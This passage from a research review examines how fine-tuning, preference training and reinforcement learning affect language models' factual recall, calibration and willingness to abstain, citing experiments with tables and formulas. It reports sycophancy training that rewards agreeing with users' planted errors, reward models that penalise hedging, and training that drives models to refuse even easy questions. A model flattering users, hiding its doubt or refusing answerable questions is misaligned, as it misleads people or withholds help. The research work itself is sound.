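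The effect on accuracy depended heavily on whether the training set still contained known facts of the affected kind. When it did, accuracy declined slowly at first as the researchers replaced more of them with unknown ones. When they removed all the known facts of that kind, even a small number of unknown ones reduced accuracy sharply. Part of this drop could come from the lack of practice on known facts of that kind rather than from the unknown facts. Training a model with no examples of that kind would measure that part.

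Dang and colleagues next varied the wording of questions that require a step of reasoning about a person. After training on unknown facts with one wording, they tested the model on known facts with others:

| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
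| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

The loss depended on the wording and hardly at all on the meaning. Training on "Is it odd?" did more harm to answers about whether someone's birth year is even than to answers to a paraphrase of the original question. As in Kaplan's result for names, the damage spread to inputs that looked like the new training examples.

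Dang's team and Zucchet's disagree over what goes wrong inside the model. Dang and colleagues found that after the model learned unknown facts, the person's name had less influence, through attention, on how the rest of the question was processed. A training penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs from changing reduced the losses on the affected kind of fact. But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns changed very little during fine-tuning, and they traced the damage to the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store much of their factual knowledge. They reproduced the main features of the collapse in a tiny network with no attention. Kaplan's interference account also places the damage in stored associations. The models differ so much in size that both mechanisms could be real.

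Dang and colleagues also trained a model on unknown facts, then on a small number of known ones that made up 5 to 20 percent of the data. At 20 percent, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same known examples through the training set helped much less. The test questions concerned people who did not appear in these examples, so the model could not have relearned the answers from them. At least some of the facts it had seemed to lose must still have been stored, and the unknown examples had only made them harder to recall.

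### The size of the effect in ordinary instruction tuning

Real SFT data seldom look like lists of obscure facts. They contain requests to write emails, summarise articles or explain ideas, with facts scattered through the answers. To test a more typical case, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B for five passes on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses. They measured its factual accuracy on 229 questions that it had known well beforehand. They also had another model judge the quality of its replies:

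| Model | Factual accuracy at the end | Change from peak (points) | Change from base model (points) | Replies preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | – | – | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | −7.4 | −2.6 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | −1.7 | +3.1 | 52.3% |
| SFT of attention layers only | 86.0% | −0.9 | +4.3 | 47.2% |

The 7.4-point fall is measured from the highest accuracy in any of the three runs. Ordinary SFT reached that peak after three passes, and some of it may be luck, since it is the best of many measurements. SFT ended only 2.6 points, or six questions, below the base model. An accuracy measured on 229 questions has a standard error of about the same size, so the true effect could be zero. Stopping after three passes would have raised accuracy nearly 5 points above the base model.

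The experiment also had no version of Alpaca without unfamiliar facts, so the decline after the third pass could come from unfamiliar facts, from repeating the same examples too many times, or from both. Self-distillation reduced the decline, but this doesn't show which cause was responsible, because a penalty for moving away from the teacher should limit either kind of damage.

Fine-tuning may make a model less reliable on some facts even when the training data contain nothing unknown. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models only on MaybeKnown facts and then reclassified their whole question set. About 21 percent of HighlyKnown facts dropped to a lower category in Qwen2-7B and 14 percent in LLaMA3-8B. Part of this drop is measurement noise, because some facts change category when researchers test the same model twice. Over half of the MaybeKnown facts in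 Qwen2-7B also rose to HighlyKnown, so the net effect was not a loss.

The evidence therefore points to a small effect in general instruction tuning with few passes. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Llama 3's developers also took the precaution of choosing fine-tuning examples that agreed with what the model had learned in pretraining. The risk is greater when someone uses SFT to teach a model many new facts of one kind, such as a company's staff directory. Dang's models lost more than half of their accuracy on the affected kind of fact after only three passes, so a short training run can still do damage.

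None of these studies tests a frontier model, and nearly all use short questions with a single answer. Gekhman and colleagues note that their advice to filter out unknown examples still needs testing on longer texts, where it is harder to tell which facts a model already knows.

### What the pretraining and incentive accounts predict

Neither statistical account predicts that a model will lose facts it already knows. The pretraining account's lower bound concerns facts missing from the training data. The singleton rate cannot explain the losses either. In Kaplan's experiment, each invented place appeared in one fact, so a million name-like places and a million random identifiers had the same singleton rate, but the amount of forgetting differed between them by 35 points or more. Miao and Kearns linked the singleton rate of fine-tuning data to hallucination, but they measured false statements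 about the people in that data, not the loss of earlier knowledge.

The incentive account is closer to Kang's finding. In both, a model guesses because it never learned in training that abstaining was acceptable. But SFT involves no grading. The model imitates examples, and if every example contains an answer, it may learn to guess before any reward or benchmark is applied. A released model's guessing is therefore weak evidence that binary grading caused it, unless the model's SFT data contained enough abstentions. Changing how benchmarks score "I don't know" would also not fix errors caused by interference, which occur because the model's knowledge has become harder to retrieve.

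The losses best fit the view that many errors are failures to recall stored facts. Interference between similar names resembles the competition that Zhang, Li and colleagues found between common and rare facts, and the recovery in Dang's experiment suggests that much of the knowledge survives. Researchers could check this by giving a model Calderon's storage and recall tests before and after SFT on unfamiliar facts. If SFT mainly blocks recall, the model should still complete the original Wikipedia sentences but answer fewer of the direct questions correctly.

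## Is calibration lost after reinforcement learning from human feedback?

The pretraining account's lower bound requires calibrated base models, and the incentive account predicts that post-training makes models overconfident. A pair of plots that OpenAI published in 2023 seems to confirm both claims. Later studies support the first claim for models that answer directly, and show that the effect of post-training on calibration depends on the training method, whether the model reasons before it answers, and how researchers measure its confidence.

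### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It binned the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D and checked how often the options in each bin were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. The two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain the change.

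An ECE of 0.074 is worse than it looks, because the plots cover all four options and not just the one the model rates most likely. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on one option and is right on 86.4 percent of questions, the accuracy OpenAI reports for GPT-4 on all of MMLU. The chosen options make up a quarter of the total, and their confidence is 13.6 points too high. The other options have zero confidence, but 4.5 percent of them are right. The ECE over all options is then 0.25 × 0.136 + 0.75 × 0.045, or 0.068. The post-trained GPT-4 therefore had about the same calibration error as a model that is completely confident in every answer. If GPT-4 was less accurate on the plotted questions than on all of MMLU, its confidence was less extreme than this comparison suggests.

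The comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training at once, so it can't show whether SFT or RLHF did the damage.

### Correcting the confidence afterwards

A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had found a similar pattern in base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, larger models were better calibrated, and so were models that saw five sample questions first. Calibration also depended on the format, and became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

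Kadavath and colleagues then ran a quick experiment on versions of these models after RLHF and found them poorly calibrated. Raising the sampling temperature to T = 2.5 corrected most of the problem on three different tests. Temperature flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 2.5, an option at 97 percent, competing with three others at 1 percent each, drops to about 68 percent.

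Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so its success suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. But Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature cannot undo. Later work found that a single temperature is not always enough. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that the shift after RLHF varies in degree. Their method predicts a separate temperature for each token, and it improved calibration by 10 to 50 percent over earlier methods.

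Another way around distorted probabilities is to ask the model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other models. On three sets of questions, the stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the token probabilities, often cutting the ECE in half. This also suggests that some knowledge of uncertainty remains after RLHF. The stated confidence may still have been poorly calibrated, since half of a large error can still be large.

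### Calibration when answers can have many wordings

Multiple-choice tests say little about how a model answers open questions, where it can express the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by grouping answers with the same meaning:

1. Show the model five sample questions with answers, then ask it a new question 50 times at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.
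2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. A script compares the results of most maths problems, and another language model groups the other answers.
3. Take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, and check whether that group's answer is right.
4. Compare confidence with accuracy over up to 10,000 questions, using a smoothed version of ECE without sharp boundaries between bins.

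The study includes more than 650 such evaluations. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, among others, and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). The models answered in a few words or in a full sentence, and on the maths problems they also answered after step-by-step reasoning.

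Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions from an argument similar to the one for why the bound's calibration term should be small. If a model is 70 percent confident on questions that it gets right 60 percent of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce its loss, so pretraining should already have lowered it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

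The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. To make such an adjustment, the model has to estimate how likely it is to end up at each answer before it writes the first word. The predictions are therefore:

1. Base models that answer directly are calibrated, whatever wording they use.
2. Post-training can break calibration if it optimises something other than cross-entropy, as RLHF does. SFT, which uses cross-entropy, need not break it.
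3. Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, because the model doesn't know its final answer until it has worked it out.

The theory predicts a definite result only in the first case. In the other two, it gives no reason to expect calibration, but either outcome would be compatible with it. The theory also builds on earlier work that Nakkiran wrote with Kalai and others, so it is not fully independent of the pretraining account.

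The first prediction held in nearly all the evaluations. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest ones, and a base model's calibration did not correlate with its accuracy. A small model that answers few questions correctly can still be calibrated if its answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Kadavath and colleagues found instead that calibration improves with size, but they used multiple-choice questions, a format that small models may have trouble with.

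This is the best evidence so far that base models are calibrated on open factual questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect the same result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the training text may favour false answers to them.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Base models that reasoned before answering maths problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, for example, the most common of the 50 answers to each question was almost always right, but its share was well below 100 percent. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

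A smaller experiment tested the mechanism more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the model's answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor in the runs with reasoning and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This supports the idea that calibration requires a model to be able to predict its likely answers in advance, although the experiment covered only fifteen combinations of model and answer style on one set of problems.

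### Which part of post-training does the damage?

To compare training methods, Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model, so it isn't strictly RLHF, but it learns from the same kind of preferences.

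The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. Because all three share the same pretraining, this suggests that the change of objective caused the miscalibration. But the DPO version also had more training and saw additional data, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the objective. A useful control would continue SFT for the same number of steps on the preferred answers alone. If that model stayed calibrated, neither the extra steps nor the preferred answers could explain the miscalibration.

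Evidence from models that process both images and text also suggests that supervised fine-tuning need not hurt calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning. Calibration worsened on some datasets but improved on more.

Preference training may favour confident answers because reward models can score hedged answers lower. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored different ways of expressing certainty. On average, plain answers scored 4.03, answers with words that stress certainty scored 0.82, and hedged answers scored −1.86. A language model trained towards these scores would learn to leave out its doubts. Even at the maximum temperature, the tested language models still favoured confident wording over hedged wording, so a correction that works for probabilities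 may leave the wording overconfident.

These results complicate the incentive account. DPO and reward models of this kind are trained on comparisons between answers and don't need binary grading, so overconfidence after preference training isn't evidence that binary grading caused it.

The chat format may also contribute to miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. That bias could appear even if the model's knowledge of the subject had not changed.

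### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In maths and programming, developers often reward a model for getting the right result, which is a direct form of binary grading. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects calibration. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a method that samples several solutions to each problem, scores each as right or wrong, and makes the model more likely to produce the solutions that scored above average.

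Ma and colleagues found that the models they tested were already badly calibrated before reinforcement learning from human feedback. Every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3 on problems from two American maths competitions. They call these "base models", so their finding seems to contradict Nakkiran's results.

Most of the conflict comes from different uses of the term "base model". Ma and colleagues use it for the model they started training from, Qwen3-8B. That model had already been through post-training, and its developers call the version without it Qwen3-8B-Base. Nakkiran and colleagues tested both versions and list Qwen3-8B among the instruction-tuned models. Their theory predicts calibration only for base models that answer directly, so it doesn't cover Qwen3-8B, which was post-trained and also wrote out its reasoning before answering.

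Reasoning alone can't explain the result, because Nakkiran's base models were underconfident when they reasoned about maths problems, while Qwen3-8B was overconfident. The closest match between the two studies is post-trained models reasoning about the harder maths problems, which were overconfident in both.

How confidence is measured probably adds to the difference. Suppose a model tries a problem 50 times and gets 12 in 30 attempts and 15 in the other 20. By Nakkiran's method, its confidence in 12 is 60 percent. But once the working in an attempt has led to 15, the probability of writing "15" at the end may be close to 100 percent. A measure based on the token probabilities in one attempt can therefore show high confidence in an answer that the model would often not repeat.

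Ma and colleagues use token probabilities from individual attempts, although it is unclear which ones. Their formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which would give a 500-token solution a confidence below 1 percent even if each token had a probability of 0.99. Yet they report an average confidence of about 0.88 before training, so they may have averaged over tokens or used only the final answer.

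The table shows averages over five sets of maths problems. PCE, or positive calibration error, measures overconfidence. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Confidence measure | Training | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated in words | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
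| Stated in words | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

(For token probabilities after GRPO, the paper prints an average ECE of 0.248, but its results for the five sets average 0.263.)

ECE improved by both measures of confidence, but greater accuracy can reduce ECE by itself. A model that is always 100 percent confident has an ECE of one minus its accuracy, so it seems better calibrated whenever it gets more answers right. Ma and colleagues introduced PCE to deal with this problem, and cite its rise from 0.312 to 0.362 as evidence that the training made overconfidence worse.

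That evidence is weaker than it looks. They define PCE as the part of the ECE sum that comes from overconfident bins, so it can never exceed ECE, but they report a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.263. They probably averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins, in which case PCE can rise even if fewer answers are overconfident. PCE fell for stated confidence.

The drop in AUROC is better evidence of harm. After training, both kinds of confidence were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence was barely better than chance. Stated confidence also had a higher ECE than token probabilities before and after training, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues usually found. Which kind of confidence is more reliable evidently depends on the model and the task.

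Ma and colleagues also argue that rewarding correctness must make a model put all its probability on a single response. Their proof shows only that this is one way to get the highest reward. If a problem has two correct solutions, a model that splits its probability evenly between them earns as much. Overconfidence becomes a problem when the model can't tell which answer is right, because it then earns the most reward on average by always giving the most likely one.

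### Rewarding agreement with the user

People may also prefer answers that agree with them, and RLHF can teach a model to go along with a user's mistakes, which is called sycophancy. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether deliberately training a model to do this also damages its calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 750 steps. A response earned one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and lost one for contradicting it. Hedging earned 0.2 points, and confident wording could add up to 0.5.

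The test used 1,000 MMLU questions in five subjects and measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. A separate version of the model was trained with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to trivia questions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| After SFT on trivia | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
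| After rewards for agreement | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

Rewarding agreement raised ECE by 0.006. This difference and the difference from the SFT version could both easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41, respectively). Sahoo acknowledges this but still describes a consistent trend towards "calibration collapse". The data show no collapse, but they don't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

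Sahoo also fitted a correction to each version's probabilities, similar to a temperature but more flexible. Afterwards, ECE was 0.042 for the version rewarded for agreement and 0.037 for the SFT version. He interprets this difference as lasting damage from the reward. But the version rewarded for agreement had a lower ECE than the model it started from, which had an ECE of 0.060 after the same correction.

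The experiment was a weak test of the idea. In a sample of its responses before training, Qwen3-8B corrected two of the three planted errors. The MMLU questions also contained no user opinion for the model to agree with. A better test would measure confidence in the same answers with and without a user's mistaken suggestion in the prompt. The starting model had also been through post-training, so the experiment can't show what RLHF does to a base model.

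### Calibration error is not the δ of the bound

None of these studies measured δ, the calibration term in Kalai and colleagues' lower bound. A model can do well on δ and badly on ECE, or the reverse, because δ compares the model with its training text at a single threshold, while ECE covers every level of confidence.

For example, a four-option question has three wrong answers, so the threshold is one third. Suppose a model has 90 percent confidence in its chosen option on half the questions and 50 percent on the other half, spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other options, and gets 70 percent of each half right. Its ECE is 0.20, because its confidence is 20 points too high on one half and 20 points too low on the other. Only the chosen options are above the threshold. They receive 70 percent of the probability on average and are right 70 percent of the time, so δ is zero.

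The opposite can happen with a model that abstains. A model that correctly recalls every birthday it has seen and otherwise says "I don't know" has a δ of about 0.20 when the singleton rate is 20 percent, but the ECE of its answers is zero if it gives them with full confidence. This model is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, but it behaves as a user would want.

Nakkiran's measure of confidence is closer to the theory, because the same kind of argument about cross-entropy predicts that both its calibration error and δ should be small in base models. Base models are well calibrated by this measure, which makes a small δ more plausible. But the measure tests only the model's most common answer to each question, and it compares the model's confidence with the right answers on a benchmark, not with the frequency of statements in the training data.

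δ is also harder to interpret for a post-trained model. The theorem assumes that each fact has one wording, but a chat model may write in polite full sentences instead of the style of web pages. This moves its output away from the pretraining text even if it would give the same facts, and could make δ large without affecting confidence or accuracy.

Even a larger δ would only reduce the lower bound on the error rate, and the actual rate could rise or fall. So a finding that RLHF harms calibration is not evidence that it increases hallucination.

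Restoring calibration can increase errors. The model in the earlier example gives one option 97 percent and three others 1 percent each. Suppose the first option is right 68 percent of the time and the others are equally likely to be right when it isn't. If the model picks answers at random using its probabilities, it is wrong about 34 percent of the time. At temperature 2.5, its probabilities match the true chances almost perfectly, but it picks the weaker options more often and is wrong about 51 percent of the time. A developer can avoid this by having the model always give the most likely answer, which is wrong 32 percent of the time, and using the corrected probabilities only to report confidence.

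### Does RLHF change the hallucination rate itself?

The clearest evidence of a reduction also comes from GPT-4. On TruthfulQA, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. The post-training that made GPT-4 less calibrated on MMLU also made it less likely to choose popular falsehoods. OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the improvement may come from having seen them. A model can also learn to reject common misconceptions without learning arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

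GPT-4 had similar scores on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training, which suggests that RLHF makes little difference to the number of errors when a model must choose one of several options. But these exams don't reward abstention or require the model to invent an answer, so they can't show whether RLHF makes a model guess more often on open questions.

The evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback increases hallucination is indirect, because it comes from reward model scores rather than measurements of how often trained models hallucinate. If a reward model penalises hedging, as the one in *Relying on the Unreliable* does, training towards its scores should also discourage abstention, and some of the resulting guesses will be wrong. The same study found that people relied on plain answers 86 percent of the time and on hedged ones only 10 percent of the time, so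 removing hedges could make errors more harmful even if their number stayed the same.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised accuracy by about 11 points, while confidence became less informative. The errors were in maths, where practice in reasoning can correct mistakes, so the result may not extend to facts that a model has never learned.

A direct test would be to ask a model the same open factual questions before and after preference training, and count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The three versions of Mistral-7B would be suitable because they share their pretraining and should have learned mostly the same facts. If the DPO version gave more wrong answers and fewer abstentions than the SFT version, with about as many correct answers, preference training would have increased hallucination by encouraging guesses.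 If the DPO version gave fewer correct answers without abstaining less, it would more likely have lost knowledge or failed to retrieve it.

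## Does changing the reward for abstention change how often models guess?

The incentive account predicts that a model will learn to stop abstaining if its training reward gives nothing for "I don't know". Several groups have tested this by training copies of the same open model with different rewards. The models are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but the copies differ only in the reward.

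### Rewarding only correct answers

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. Like Ma and colleagues, they used GRPO, which reinforces the better answers in each sampled group. A binary version of the reward gave one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A ternary version gave one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus one for a wrong answer. The table shows percentages of all test questions:

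| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| | SFT on the correct answers | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| | Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| | Ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| | SFT on the correct answers | 30.1 | 69.9 | 0.0 |
| | Binary reward | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| | Ternary reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |

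The binary reward eliminated abstention in both models. Wrong answers rose in Qwen, which had abstained on a third of the questions before training. They fell in Llama, which had rarely abstained and gained 18 points of accuracy from the training.

A binary reward gives zero to both wrong answers and abstentions, so it doesn't directly favour either. Abstention disappears because some of the answers in a group are right, and when GRPO makes those answers more likely, it also makes answering in general more likely.

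The prediction concerns the difference between the two rewards. Llama gave nearly four times as many wrong answers with the binary reward as with the ternary one, and Qwen gave twelve times as many. But accuracy was also lower with the ternary reward, by 21 points in Llama and 25 in Qwen. Under the incentive account, binary rewards should raise accuracy only slightly, through lucky guesses, and these differences are far too large for that.

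SFT on the correct answers also eliminated abstention and produced more wrong answers than the binary reward did, so a model can learn to guess without any grading.

### Where the reward puts the threshold

With the ternary reward, a model that has probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average by answering. As Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR*, this is more than the zero points for abstaining only if p is above 50 percent. If abstaining earns r points instead of zero, answering pays when

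$$2p - 1 > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

Llama's abstentions roughly fit this threshold. If its binary and ternary versions would do equally well on the questions the ternary version attempted, the binary version answered about 40 percent of the rest correctly. The same assumption gives about 30 percent for Qwen. Both are below 50 percent, so abstaining was on average the better choice for these questions.

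Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied r directly. They trained Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, a small model from IBM, on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams with four options, to which they added "I Don't Know". A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one cost a point. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

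| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Abstention rose with its reward in both models. Neither model abstained at a reward of −0.5, as the formula predicts, because even a random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly and 32.5 percent wrongly. The highest reward removed about two thirds of these errors, but it also removed almost as many correct answers. The test set had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall in errors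 is too large to be due to chance.

The same method failed on open-ended maths problems. Granite initially abstained on only 0.03 percent of them, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with r = −0.25, Granite still never abstained, although its accuracy rose from 46 to 66 percent. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first fine-tuning it on examples in which a random 30 percent of the answers were "I don't know". It then abstained on 39 percent of the problems, got 35 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. They describe this as halving the original model's errors for a modest loss of accuracy. Compared with the model trained without this fine-tuning, however, its error rate was 8 points lower and its accuracy was 31 points lower.

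### A reward for making no false statements

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a way to reduce errors with much smaller drawbacks. They trained Qwen3-8B on requests people had sent to chatbots, and collected web pages relevant to each request. A second model compared each response with these pages. A response earned one point if it contradicted none of them and zero otherwise.

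"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. With this reward alone, the best strategy would be never to answer. A penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities prevented this, as did the researchers' decision to stop training if a version lost more than 10 percent on any test of general ability.

On PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects, the original model gave wrong answers to 71.2 percent of the questions and abstained on about 8 percent, even though it was prompted to say "I don't know" when uncertain. After training, it gave wrong answers to 26.8 percent and abstained on 55.2 percent. Correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18 percent. When a different prompt required a guess, the trained model's accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent before training, so the model had not lost the facts.

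The model avoided about 18 wrong answers for every correct answer it lost. In Jha's experiment, Qwen avoided only about one wrong answer per correct answer lost. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, since a model rarely guesses an obscure fact correctly but can often pick the right answer from four options. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Chen's model avoided about five wrong answers for each correct answer lost.

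Chen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for overall quality, as rated by another model. The trained model still answered 68.8 percent of PopQA questions wrongly, so further reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the improvement. They did not train a version with an ordinary binary reward, so their experiment doesn't measure that reward's effect.

### Why training can end in constant abstention

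Granite's constant abstention may have been a reasonable response to its reward. It got about 47 percent of the questions right, well below the 65 percent needed to make answering worthwhile. At that accuracy, a model that cannot tell which of its answers are right earns the most reward by never answering.

That explanation doesn't work for the search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026). Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one zero and a refusal 0.05, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was above 5 percent. When refusal earned no reward, the trained model answered 49 percent of questions correctly. With the 0.05 reward, it refused 99.9 percent and answered none correctly.

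The way GRPO scales rewards can explain why such a small reward had such a large effect. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that early in training, a group contains six wrong answers and two refusals:

1. The rewards are 0 for the wrong answers and 0.05 for the refusals. Their average is 0.0125 and their standard deviation is about 0.022.
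2. After scaling, each refusal has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58.
3. If refusals earned 1 point instead of 0.05, the average and the standard deviation would both be twenty times larger, and the scaled values would be exactly the same.

Until correct answers appear, a tiny reward for abstaining therefore pushes the model towards abstention as strongly as a large one. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, the most common groups affecting abstention were those with only wrong answers and abstentions. They call the result an "abstention trap". Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

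Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by first fine-tuning the model on 5,000 searches by a stronger model. With a refusal reward of 0.2, it then refused 23.9 percent of questions. Compared with a version that earned nothing for refusing, its wrong answers fell from 43.6 to 27.3 percent and its correct answers fell from 55.2 to 48.8 percent.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (August 2026) argue that GRPO's scaling is not the only cause. They prove for a simplified model that training can drift towards constant abstention when answering every question would lose points on average, decisions about different questions share parameters, and the model can abstain during training.

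Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the internal score that determines a through a logistic function. Training changes v in proportion to

$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr]$$

where m is the average number of points earned by answering, v₀ is the score before training, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers often rely on this penalty to prevent extreme changes. But the factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no push back from either of them.

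This matters because the model's decisions about whether to answer share parameters, so hard questions can teach it to abstain on easy ones too. Suppose the model has 90 percent accuracy on half of the questions and 20 percent on the other half, and a right answer gains one point while a wrong answer loses 4.5. Answering gains an average of 0.45 points on an easy question but loses 3.4 on a hard one, for an overall average loss of about 1.5. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from −1.5 towards zero, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement. In Che's simulation with these accuracies, the model stopped answering altogether, although the best strategy was to answer about 47 percent of the questions. If a wrong answer loses only one point, answering everything gains 0.1 points on average, and the first condition no longer holds.

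Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with the model's first token determining whether it answered or refused. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right at least 94 percent of the time. In a control run that differed only in removing the rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the drop.

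The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as quickly, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then began answering most of the easy questions again.

The first condition also fits Jha's results. Granite's collapse began when the break-even confidence rose above the model's accuracy of about 47 percent. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5 percent, and the break-even confidence never reached that level. But meeting the condition only makes a collapse possible and doesn't guarantee one. Both of Gao's models were initially right in fewer than half of their attempts on Natural Questions, yet after training with the ternary reward, Llama still answered 46 percent of the questions and Qwen 17 percent. Che and colleagues also built their training mixture to meet the condition. They haven't tested models that refuse in their own words.

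### Rewards that depend on the question

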